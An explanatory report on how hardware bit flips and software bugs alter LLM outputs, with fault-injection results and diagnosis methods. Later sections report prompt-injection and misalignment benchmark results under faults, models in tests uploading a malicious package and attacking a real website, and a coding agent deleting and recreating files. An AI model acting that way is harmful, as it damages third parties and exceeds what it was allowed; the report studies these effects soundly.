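Faults at some tokens harm the final answer much more than faults at others. *Not All Errors Are Equal* took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions the final answer was almost always correct, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. The paper suggests that critical tokens are often numbers or turning points in the reasoning.

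### Passing values and stored weights

The same study compared faults in passing values with faults in weights. It tested three models, each with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per test and repeating each question ten times. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in percent, on four of the tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, and HumanEval consists of programming problems.

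| Task | No fault | Wrong value while reading the prompt | Wrong value at the first token | Wrong value at a later token | Wrong weight from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 82.1 |
| GSM8K | 61.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 59.3 |
| HumanEval | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 38.2 |

On ARC and BoolQ, the first token of the answer determines whether the answer is right, so faults during that token do the most harm and later faults hardly matter. Math and programming answers are longer, and the model uses a wrong weight to calculate every token in them.

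Sun and colleagues restored the original weight before each new test, so their results describe one answer at a time. On a real server, a wrong weight would also affect later answers.

The losses in the table are small, but accuracy doesn't capture every change. It stays the same when a wrong answer turns into a different wrong answer, or when one answer becomes correct by luck and another becomes wrong. In a translation task on a mixture-of-experts model, Sun and colleagues injected faults into the router, the part that selects which experts process each token. The selection changed in 78.6% of tests, and at least one word or word piece of the translation changed in 47.4% of those. About 37% of the translations therefore changed, but a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 2.1%.

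### Crashes and silent errors

One of the first studies of such faults in language models, by Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman in 2023, concluded that the models were quite resilient to transient faults. Sun and colleagues question how far this applies to current models. They point out that the study tested models with 39 to 223 million weights on only ten inputs per dataset. They also point out that it judged answers by word-for-word matching and a numerical measure of similarity, which may miss changes in meaning.

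Another problem with these experiments is that many tools corrupt only the output of an operation such as a matrix multiplication. *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, from the University of British Columbia (UBC) laboratory behind the 2023 study, reports that real faults do not always end up there. Tools that change only the model's numbers miss the crashes that happen when a fault corrupts a memory address.

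In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions that a GPU was running, which let them capture crashes as well. They tested six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, and ran each model 4,000 times with one to eight faults per run. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any token differed from the fault-free answer. On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault and 85.6% of runs with eight faults were abnormal.

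These two figures fit together well. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the chance with eight faults would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 = 85.9%

So the faults seem to have acted almost independently, with little sign that one fault made the next more dangerous.

Nearly all the abnormal runs were crashes. In a further 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors, apparently the total for all six models, which would be 1.1% of runs. Their tests of individual bits support that reading. Flipping most bits caused a silent error in about 1% of runs or less, but flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused one in up to 24%. The average for a random bit is a little over 1%. A single random fault therefore left the answer unchanged about 78% of the time, crashed the program about 21% of the time, and silently changed the text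 about 1% of the time.

More than 90% of the crashes came from invalid memory addresses and similar illegal operations. Among the silent errors, 89% began with a wrong number. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. The other 11% began with a wrong but valid address, so the program read or wrote a value in the wrong place.

The effect also depended on where in the model the error occurred. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of errors in the final layer, which calculates the token scores, led to a wrong output. Errors in normalization layers generally did so less than 2% of the time.

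### Gibberish and fluent mistakes

Sun and colleagues divided wrong answers on GSM8K into two types. Distorted answers consist of repeated or meaningless tokens, while subtly wrong ones are readable but incorrect. Yang shows both types for a question about the weight of a bag of candy, whose correct answer is 2,600 grams. One fault produced a long row of exclamation marks. Another produced a readable calculation that used 5 chocolate bars instead of 25 and arrived at 1,800 grams.

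Flipping two random bits in a weight distorted 13.3% of the model's answers. The model was apparently Qwen2.5 7B. Faults in temporary values distorted about 1% of answers.

The 13.3% probably reflects how often the flips hit the highest exponent bit. Two random flips in a 16-bit number hit that bit 12.5% of the time, and Sun and colleagues found that the top two bits caused most of the distorted answers and that fraction bits caused none. Whether a weight fault leads to gibberish therefore seems to depend mainly on whether it hits the highest exponent bit. If so, a server with such a fault would probably give gibberish to many users in a row, and the operator would soon find out.

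Fluent mistakes are harder to count. Sun and colleagues report that most wrong answers were of the subtle type, except those from Qwen with weight faults. But they compared each answer with the correct solution rather than with the model's own fault-free answer, so their count includes mistakes the models make without any fault. Faults in temporary values hardly changed accuracy in math, so most of the subtly wrong answers in those tests were probably ordinary mistakes.

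Weight faults lowered Qwen's accuracy by 13.1% of its normal level. Almost exactly the same share of its answers were distorted, so gibberish alone could explain the loss. Another model, Falcon3 7B, lost 9.4% and produced less gibberish, so fluent mistakes probably explain more of its loss.

| Simulated fault | Text unchanged | Crash | Gibberish | Fluent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit in a GPU instruction (Chai and colleagues, six models) | about 78% | about 21% | about 1%, including fluent mistakes | included under gibberish |
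| One or two bits in a passing value (Sun and colleagues, Qwen on GSM8K) | not reported | not simulated | 0.9% to 1.2% | hardly more than without a fault |
| Two bits in a weight (Sun and colleagues, Qwen on GSM8K) | not reported | not simulated | 13.3% | no clear increase |

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, used a finer classification. They flipped bits throughout the weights of three reasoning models working on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and of several programming models. They sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

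- token corruption, meaning repeated or malformed tokens
- language drift, in which grammatical text mixes languages such as English and Chinese
- logical corruption, in which fluent text contains contradictions, wrong derivations or loops
- premature termination, in which the model stops before finishing its reasoning

At low error rates, most corrupted answers had logical flaws. In the math tests, language drift and premature termination appeared as the rate rose, and token corruption became the most common problem at high rates. The programming models changed more abruptly. Their corrupted answers mostly had logical flaws until about one bit in a billion was wrong, and were all gibberish above that rate.

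A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so a flip rate of one in a billion means about 112 flips, of which about seven would hit a weight's highest exponent bit. The collapse into gibberish is therefore unsurprising. At the lowest rate tested, one in a trillion, about nine in ten trials on such a model would contain no flips. Unless Wen and colleagues excluded the mistakes the models make anyway, many of the logical flaws at that rate must have been unrelated to faults.

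*Not All Errors Are Equal* also reports language drift, in which a DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. A fault can thus move a model from one learned pattern to another without making its text incoherent.

The number format also makes a large difference. In a whole-number format, flipping a single bit cannot make a weight astronomically large. Sun and colleagues found that versions of Qwen with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly all their accuracy under weight faults. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a more extreme test, which flipped three of every 10,000 bits in a small model with 8-bit weights, about 300,000 times the rate at which the programming models collapsed. In 474 of 500 trials, the model's perplexity stayed at or below 100, the study's threshold for catastrophic failure.

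Larger models were not clearly more or less vulnerable to faults. Sun and colleagues found no consistent trend among Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and Chai and colleagues found that the effect of size varied with the task and model family.

### Long reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances both to make errors and to correct them. Sun and colleagues had two models solve GSM8K problems with and without written reasoning. When the models wrote out their reasoning, temporary faults during the reasoning barely affected the final answers, and faults in the weights reduced accuracy to about 90% of normal. Both models lost more accuracy when they had to answer directly. The models sometimes produced a wrong token but recovered later in the reasoning.

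Experiments on healthy hardware give mixed support for this explanation. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue, and the models often still reached the right answer. But the four models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers had located the error for them. The paper identifies the models' main weakness as a failure to notice errors in their own reasoning. Training may explain part of the difference, since the first study used models built for long reasoning and the second used ordinary instruction-following models.

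The fault studies seem to conflict on math. Sun and colleagues found that GSM8K was the most vulnerable task, with an average loss of 3.85%, but Chai and colleagues found it among the most robust. In the latter study, some models still gave the correct answer in about 60% of runs with eight faults.

The type of fault probably explains this. Sun and colleagues' 3.85% is an average over two models and three types of fault, and nearly all of it comes from the two results for weight faults, 13.1% and 9.4%. Chai and colleagues simulated only passing faults. Both studies therefore suggest that a single passing fault seldom ruins a math answer. Chai and colleagues used just one sample question or passage per task because their method is slow, so their ranking of tasks is weak evidence.

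Most of these experiments inject exactly one fault per answer, however long the answer is, so they leave out another effect of length. In practice, hardware has far more time to make an error while a model reasons for an hour than while it replies in a second.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts in several steps. It sends a command to a tool, for example to run a search or make a bank transfer, then reads the result and decides what to do next. A wrong command can have consequences outside the text, but the agent may also detect the error from the result.

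Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, describe their work as the first systematic study of random hardware faults in agents. They did 6,814 runs of 218 tasks from three benchmarks, with a fault in more than 4,300 of the runs. Each fault flipped two random bits in one weight, which stayed wrong for the whole run.

Two kinds of error were easy to recognize: "token storms", in which the model repeated one token until it reached the length limit, and malformed tool calls, in which the command did not have the form the tool requires. The table shows the results, in percent, for AgentDojo, the only one of the three benchmarks with several steps per task.

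| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after a malformed call | Tasks completed, no fault | Tasks completed, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 11.3 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 56.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.3 | 61.4 | 25.9 | 51.0 | 57.0 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 32.0 | 28.4 |

Some agents recovered from a malformed call by noticing that their command had changed nothing, or by comparing the call with the tool's description and correcting it. None recovered from a token storm, partly because the benchmark's software ends a run when the model produces no valid action.

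The 61.4% for Qwen3.8 is hard to interpret. The paper describes it in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of tool calls. The model also completed more tasks with faults than without, so it probably often makes malformed calls on healthy hardware too.

Faults increased the amount of text the agents produced by 38% on average. Rubey and colleagues attribute this increase to recovery, but 96% of the additional tokens came from runs with token storms, from which no agent recovered. Successful recovery must have added much less text.

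A few faults produced fluent, valid actions that were wrong. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third escalated a problem to the wrong place. Checking the form of a command would not catch these errors. Rubey and colleagues give examples but no count, so the share of faults that lead to plausible but wrong actions is unknown.

### Refusals and other safety behavior

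Rubey and colleagues also measured two kinds of safety behavior. One was resistance to prompt injection, which they measured with AgentDojo, a test of whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. On average, random faults made almost no difference to the success rate of these attacks, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite.

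An average can hide a few harmful faults. The researchers took one random fault after which Qwen3.6 had obeyed an injected instruction, and ran the whole benchmark again with that fault in place. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and in tasks involving the messaging service Slack it rose from 57% to 92%. The model still completed its normal tasks about as often as before, 58% compared with 56%. The researchers tested only this one fault, and chose it because it had already caused a failure, so the result is little evidence of how common such faults are. But it suggests that a random fault can weaken a model's resistance to manipulation without making the model visibly worse at its normal tasks.

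The other test, Agentic Misalignment, puts agents in fictional scenarios where they can act harmfully. With faults, the share of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite.

The increase for Qwen3.6 may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 18 harmful actions in 54 runs without faults and 38 in 90 runs with them. If those are the actual counts, a difference at least this large would occur nearly 30% of the time even if faults had no effect. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

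No published study appears to have measured whether random faults change how often a chat model refuses harmful requests. Deliberately chosen bit changes have altered models in targeted ways, which shows that small changes can be enough, but not that random faults would produce them.

### The chance that a given answer is affected

The chance that a fault changes an answer is the product of two factors:

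P(changed answer) = P(fault during the answer) × P(not masked, given a fault)

The experiments estimate only the second factor, the chance that a fault changes the output. For a random flip in a GPU instruction, that chance is about 22% if crashes count as changes and about 1% if only silently altered text counts. The 22% covers only runs with a flip and includes crashes, so it does not mean that one answer in five is wrong.

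The first factor lacks public data, since the published fleet rates come from training. Suppose, for illustration, that a single passing fault struck one answer in a million. With a 1.1% chance that the fault silently changes the text, about one answer in 90 million would be altered. If faults were a thousand times as common, it would be about one in 90,000.

Wen and colleagues list typical bit error rates for different kinds of hardware. These rates give the share of bits that are wrong without stating a period of time, so they cannot show how many faults occur while a model writes an answer. For a weight, the first factor also has to include faults that occurred before the answer began.

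A defective GPU may make many errors during one answer. If *n* errors act independently and each has a chance *p* of changing the text, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With *p* at 1.1%, about 63 errors would give an even chance of a change, leaving crashes aside. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one defect tends to affect the same circuit repeatedly. They may also differ from the injected faults. Most of these experiments flipped one or two bits of a single number, whereas Tung and colleagues' circuit simulation showed silent corruption following structured patterns across bits and neighboring values. The second factor could therefore be higher or lower on a defective chip than in these tests.

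## Incidents in which the cause was first misjudged

Unlike researchers who simulate a fault, engineers who run a live system see the effects first and have to work backward to the cause. Several companies have published accounts of incidents in which the cause was unclear or the first explanation was wrong. In some, a defective chip looked like a bug in the training code, while in others a software bug looked like a worse model or a defective chip.

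### Loss spikes that came and went

During a training run at ByteDance, the loss suddenly spiked. The engineers restarted from the same checkpoint on the same cluster and saw a similar spike. A failure that repeats usually points to something that is the same each time, such as a bug in the code or a bad batch of data. But the third and fourth runs went smoothly, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. They made ten runs in all, and the loss also spiked in the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, at completely different steps from before.

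Zheng and colleagues argue that a coding error would normally occur at a consistent point, whereas these spikes came at random and with very large gradients. The engineers stopped the training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

The irregular timing was a good reason to suspect the hardware, but it wasn't proof. Rounding can vary between runs, so an unstable run on healthy hardware could also spike in one attempt and not in the next. The offline tests settled the question. The second spike may have resembled the first because some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors only with certain input values, and a rerun gives the GPU almost the same values.

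Another ByteDance job, with around 10,000 GPUs, allowed a more direct comparison. The loss and the gradients spiked, and the monitoring system AEGIS traced a silent corruption to one GPU. Lei and colleagues report that the spikes disappeared when the engineers removed that GPU and resumed training.

### Error messages that pointed to correct code

Two other faults at ByteDance crashed the training of mixture-of-experts models. One is the case of mismatched sizes mentioned earlier. The software counts how many tokens each expert will receive, reserves memory to match, and then sorts the tokens into place. A wrong number in this process made two sizes disagree, and the program stopped a few lines later. (Zheng and colleagues blame the counting in their text, but their code listing marks a neighboring operation, which records the expert for each token.)

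In the other crash, the software divided each token's number by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder, so that the number would fit the model's token lookup table. The GPU returned a wrong remainder, and the program tried to read outside the table. A correct remainder is always smaller than the vocabulary size, so this one was a clue to faulty arithmetic, but the crash happened at the later line that used the table.

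Both crashes looked like ordinary bugs, with an error that pointed to a specific line of code. A developer could study that line for days without finding anything wrong, because the damage had happened earlier. Zheng and colleagues don't describe how the engineers solved these two cases, but the engineers generally confirmed that a GPU was defective by replaying the workload.

### A machine at Adept

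*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes a similar problem in a large training run at Adept, an AI company. The loss suddenly became NaN. The engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the NaN came back at a different step.

Elsen and colleagues suspected the hardware fairly early, because in their experience a modern language model almost never goes from normal to NaN in one step for any other reason. But they couldn't yet rule out random differences in rounding, so they made the training fully deterministic. The numbers then matched exactly from run to run until the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. Later, one run produced no NaN at that stage, but its loss differed slightly from the loss in every earlier run. They treat this as the decisive evidence of a hardware fault. The memory error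 counters showed nothing unusual.

The next test was arguably stronger, since some software bugs also depend on timing and can give different results from run to run. The engineers ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine, and within 1,000 seconds one machine gave a different result. After they replaced it, training ran for weeks without a NaN, whereas a software bug would probably have remained.

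The slightly different loss worried the team more than the NaNs did, because nobody would have noticed it in normal training. When a run slowly diverges, the team usually blames its training settings, but small hardware errors that build up could produce the same curve. The engineers wondered whether this had happened in their earlier runs, but they had no way to tell.

The team then had the machines regularly compare checksums of their weights and optimizer states. If one machine made an error while updating its copy, its checksum should differ from all the others. The team saw some cases like that, but in one case about a third of the machines had one checksum and the rest had another. That many machines could not have made the same error independently.

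The likely explanation was that the machines share gradients in a ring. Each machine passes finished parts of the sum to its neighbor, which stores them and passes them on. If a value changes between two machines, every machine further along the ring receives the wrong value. This fits the checksums well, although Elsen and colleagues don't report finding the faulty connection. AEGIS, by contrast, found no such corruption at ByteDance.

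Elsen and colleagues also write that faults in a machine usually appear within 1,000 seconds of testing and almost never after 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). ByteDance's later experience suggests that this was too optimistic, since some of its GPUs took days to repeat an error, and tests that stop after a few hours would usually miss such faults.

### A hardware alarm with a software cause

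ByteDance also had the opposite problem when AEGIS raised an alarm over the software bug mentioned earlier. The training software had read invalid input data, which caused one of its kernels to write outside its assigned memory, and a repeated calculation no longer matched the original. Lei and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training software rather than to a hardware fault. They don't say how long the engineers took to find this out.

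During the deployment, AEGIS also issued 21 warnings about unusual numbers that it had not confirmed by repeating the calculation. Eleven came from GPUs that the engineers later confirmed as faulty, and six came from the one suspicious GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs in the first phase of training, when the numbers in a model are often unusual anyway, and were probably false alarms. Lei and colleagues don't account for the remaining one. An engineer who removed a GPU after every warning would probably have discarded some healthy ones.

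### Nonsense from ChatGPT

The best-documented cases of strange output from deployed models were caused by software. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users meaningless answers. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) quotes one that contained the phrase "grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type" and then repeated "Happy listening!" over and over.

Users offered explanations before OpenAI did. One thought the model was hallucinating, which usually means confidently stating something false. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reports another guess, that the temperature was too high. This setting controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at high values the text becomes incoherent.

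The cause was a bug in an update meant to improve the service. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the kernels that run the model gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. As a result, the model chose slightly wrong numbers, which stood for the wrong tokens. The guess about temperature was wrong but close, because temperature also affects which tokens are chosen.

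OpenAI announced an investigation on its status page and listed the cause as identified seven minutes later. The service was back to normal about seven and a half hours after the announcement. The page doesn't describe the test that identified the bug, but the problem ended after a software fix.

The GPUs correctly ran programs that were wrong for those configurations, so this was not a hardware fault. Someone who knew only that the nonsense appeared on some machines and not others could easily have blamed the chips, especially since a flipped bit in a weight can produce very similar text. Different results on different machines are therefore only weak evidence of a defective chip, unless the machines are of the same type and run the same software.

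### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. The early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

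One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model. After Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among servers, the share rose to a peak of 16%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives this figure.

Another bug was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The remaining bug was in the compiler for the TPUs, and it sometimes caused the operation that selects the most likely next tokens to return the wrong ones.

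The compiler bug was especially easy to confuse with a defective chip. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug's effects changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's defective GPUs had also behaved differently when engineers added code to observe them. The reports were more confusing because Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the symptoms varied between them.

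None of the three bugs was a hardware fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, reports that software fixes ended the problems and credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. It also denies that the company lowered quality on purpose to cope with demand. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the bugs, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Models in the fault-injection experiments also recovered this way, so ordinary quality tests could miss a hardware fault for the same reason.

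### Coding agents that seemed to get worse

A limited search found no report from 2025 or 2026 in which a company traced odd output from a deployed model to a faulty chip. In the nearest case, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse after a new model launched in September 2025, and OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account, reports that the team tested the model on each type of hardware in use and found that it did slightly worse on some of the older hardware. A statistical analysis of user retention gave this some support, and the team removed the machines. But Tibo doesn't call them defective. A weakness shared by a whole type of machine is more likely to come from its software or number formats than from broken circuits, though older chips are also more likely to be worn.

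The other findings were unrelated to chips. Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. The engineers traced this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce, and estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's wrong TPU setting and simulated bit flips in a DeepSeek model had also put foreign characters into English answers, so a sudden change of language does little to identify its cause.

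Users also reported that Codex sometimes deleted files and created them again, which could look alarming in an agent with access to someone's work. The model did this after an attempt to edit a file had failed, apparently just to complete the edit. The cause was the model's learned behavior, and the team planned to train later models not to do it.

Tibo and the team investigated the complaints carefully but found no single large cause. An outside user later found a software fault that they had missed. According to johnzfitch's timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault was in a version of the Codex program released on October 1, 2025, a month before the team published its account. The user reported the cause on January 8, 2026.

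Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had similar trouble in early 2026, and users complained for about two months. Anthropic found three problems in the software around the model and none in the models themselves, according to Willison's (2026) summary, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One began on March 26 with a change that was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, although its weights had not changed.

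### Suspected misbehavior

The same limited search found no case in which apparently misaligned behavior turned out to be caused by a hardware fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* does describe a set of incidents involving faulty infrastructure, in which models reached the open internet during evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

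All the incidents took place in test environments that were built by the same outside partner and accidentally gave the models false information. The Next Web therefore regards them as a problem with the supply of tests rather than as independent failures of four models. That is reasonable as an account of their common cause, but the faulty environments explain only part of what happened. The models still carried out the attacks, and a better-behaved model might have stopped when something looked wrong.

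### Which incidents become known

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices the problem, finds its cause and decides to publish it. Dramatic faults are much more likely to be noticed, but most of the incidents that AEGIS confirmed were not dramatic. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, monitoring the loss and the size of the gradients would have revealed 25% of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs.

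Faults that recur quickly are also easier to diagnose. ByteDance's engineers saw spikes in six of ten runs. If a fault caused a spike in only one run out of 100, they would have needed 69 more runs for an even chance of seeing it again. Most teams would attribute the spike to chance after the first smooth rerun and continue training. Zheng and colleagues estimate that repeated runs can find a fault that shows up 10% of the time using about 0.3% of the computing needed to train the model. Finding a fault that shows up 0.01% of the time would take almost three times the computing of the full training run.

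Some incidents probably still have the wrong explanation. Suppose engineers change the code after a loss spike and restart the job on different machines. If the spike doesn't return, they may credit the new code when the real reason is that the job no longer uses a defective GPU. A team may also wrongly blame hardware if it replaces a machine and an intermittent software bug happens not to recur.

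The lack of published cases of hardware faults in deployed models is weak evidence that such faults don't occur. Anthropic took weeks to recognize a bug that at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. By the rough estimate given earlier, copies of a model that run on a defective GPU would produce about the same share of answers, and only some of those answers would be wrong, so complaints about them would be scattered and hard to connect. Until the Codex team improved its feedback tool in October 2025, it couldn't trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it.

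In the published cases, engineers have mistaken hardware faults for software bugs, an automatic check has mistaken a software bug for a hardware fault, and users have mistaken software bugs for a decline in the model. Working out how often these mistakes happen would require a record of every unexplained incident in a fleet over some period, including the unsolved ones. The closest public example is the month of ByteDance records that Wan and colleagues analyzed, but it includes too few NaN cases to give a reliable rate.

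## Telling a hardware fault from a software bug or chance variation

The most reliable way to find out whether a chip caused a strange result is to run the same computation on another machine and compare the bits. Healthy machines of the same type must produce identical bits if they carry out the same operations in the same order on the same inputs. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat any difference from a healthy machine as a sign of a hardware fault. In practice, the comparison can turn out in several ways:

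| Outcome of repeating the computation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every machine gives the same odd result | the software, the data, the settings or the model itself |
| One machine differs and the others agree | a hardware fault in that machine |
| Results vary on many machines | an uncontrolled order of operations, or a software bug that depends on timing |
| The odd result never returns | unclear |

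An approximate comparison would be easier but less useful, because no single tolerance suits every part of a model. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores for the next token, while the same difference in the loss may indicate a serious bug. An exact comparison avoids this problem, but it works only if healthy machines give identical bits, which by default they often don't.

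### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in 2025, explains this with a number format that keeps only three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 = 1253.4 becomes 1250. Adding another 23.4 shows why order matters. With *a* = 1230 and *b* = *c* = 23.4:

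(a + b) + c = 1250 + 23.4 = 1273.4, rounded to 1270

a + (b + c) = 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, rounded to 1280

Both results are correct by the rules of the format. Real formats keep more digits, but a single matrix multiplication adds thousands of products for each output value. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

### Differences between healthy training runs

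Several ordinary events change the order of addition during training. Some kernels add many values to the same place in memory, in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. The network also affects the order, because GPUs add up their gradients as they pass them along. If a network card fails or a connection slows down, the communication software may switch to a different route, which changes the order. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network layouts, and the loss differed by up to roughly 0.01 within 100 steps.

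Cluster size is a bigger problem for diagnosis. Few companies can spare 10,000 GPUs to repeat a failed run, so engineers usually repeat it on fewer. The training software then divides the work differently and may combine operations in other ways. In the ByteDance test mentioned earlier, this is why moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. An engineer comparing only the loss curves could not have told the two causes apart.

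ByteDance's solution is deterministic training, which fixes everything that could change the arithmetic. The software records the random seeds, always uses the same kernels, and adds gradients in a set order regardless of network conditions. Engineers can then exactly reproduce the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. According to Zheng and colleagues, deterministic training changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. ByteDance keeps these settings on during normal training, so a replay of a failed run uses the same kernels and order of operations as the original.

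### Other users' requests

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on healthy hardware, even with greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab found that, during inference, this variation mostly doesn't come from parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, although many people blame that. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, and it notes that the kernels that normally run a language model are repeatable in the same way.

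The variation comes from other users' requests, which a server processes in the same batch to save time. The best way to divide the work depends on the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of a kernel that adds four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. With one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors, which calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to add all four numbers for a request itself, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last bits, which is enough to change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

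An answer that changes when somebody asks again is very weak evidence of a hardware fault, because the answer can also depend on how busy the server is. Users cannot see or control that load, so the variation seems random. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software company's summary of work at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 matched when the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

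Determinism slows inference much more than it slowed ByteDance's training runs. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a deterministic answer can force the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut output by 56%. The difference is probably because calculations stay the same size from step to step in most training but change size constantly on a busy server. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, offer batch-invariant modes, but according to *LLM-42*, people mainly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

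CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that most of the normal, fast kernels add numbers in the same order every time. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

An operator could use such a system to test a suspicious answer by running the saved prompt on two machines in deterministic mode, although none of these projects was designed to find defective chips. CoRun guarantees identical answers only for the same type of hardware, software version, number format and division of the model among GPUs, so it couldn't compare an old chip with a new one. A deterministic mode may also replace the kernel in which the error originally occurred. Since some defects affect only certain kernels, a faulty GPU could then pass the test. This is less likely with CoRun because it keeps more of the original kernels.

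### Finding one GPU among thousands

Wan and colleagues report that when a training job at ByteDance fails with no obvious cause, engineers first run diagnostic tests, then restart the job, then undo recent code changes. The engineers replay the computation only if all of that fails. In 19 training jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, restarting alone resolved 22.7% of failures, undoing code changes resolved 9.2%, and only 1.2% needed a replay.

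This order saves time, but it can hide a defective GPU. If a job passes the tests and runs normally after a restart, the system classifies the problem as temporary, although a GPU that rarely makes errors would look the same. A successful run after a code change is similarly ambiguous. ByteDance reduces this ambiguity by keeping the job on the same machines when it changes the code.

Wan and colleagues' replay method finds a faulty machine by testing machines in groups. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty. The engineers divide them into six groups of four and replay the job on each group. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 gives a wrong result. They then form six new groups, and the one with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 also gives a wrong result. Only machine 13 was in both groups, so it is the faulty one. But the method shortens the model to save time,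 which changes the calculations, and a defect that depends on particular inputs may not show up.

SDCHunter, which ByteDance used to find the 40 defective GPUs mentioned earlier, tests GPUs on the original model and data. In a large training run, a group of GPUs holds each copy of the model. The group is divided into stages, and each stage calculates some of the layers and passes its results to the next. After a loss spike or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter goes back to the latest checkpoint, splits the groups into two halves, and has both halves process the same data that the job was using when it failed.

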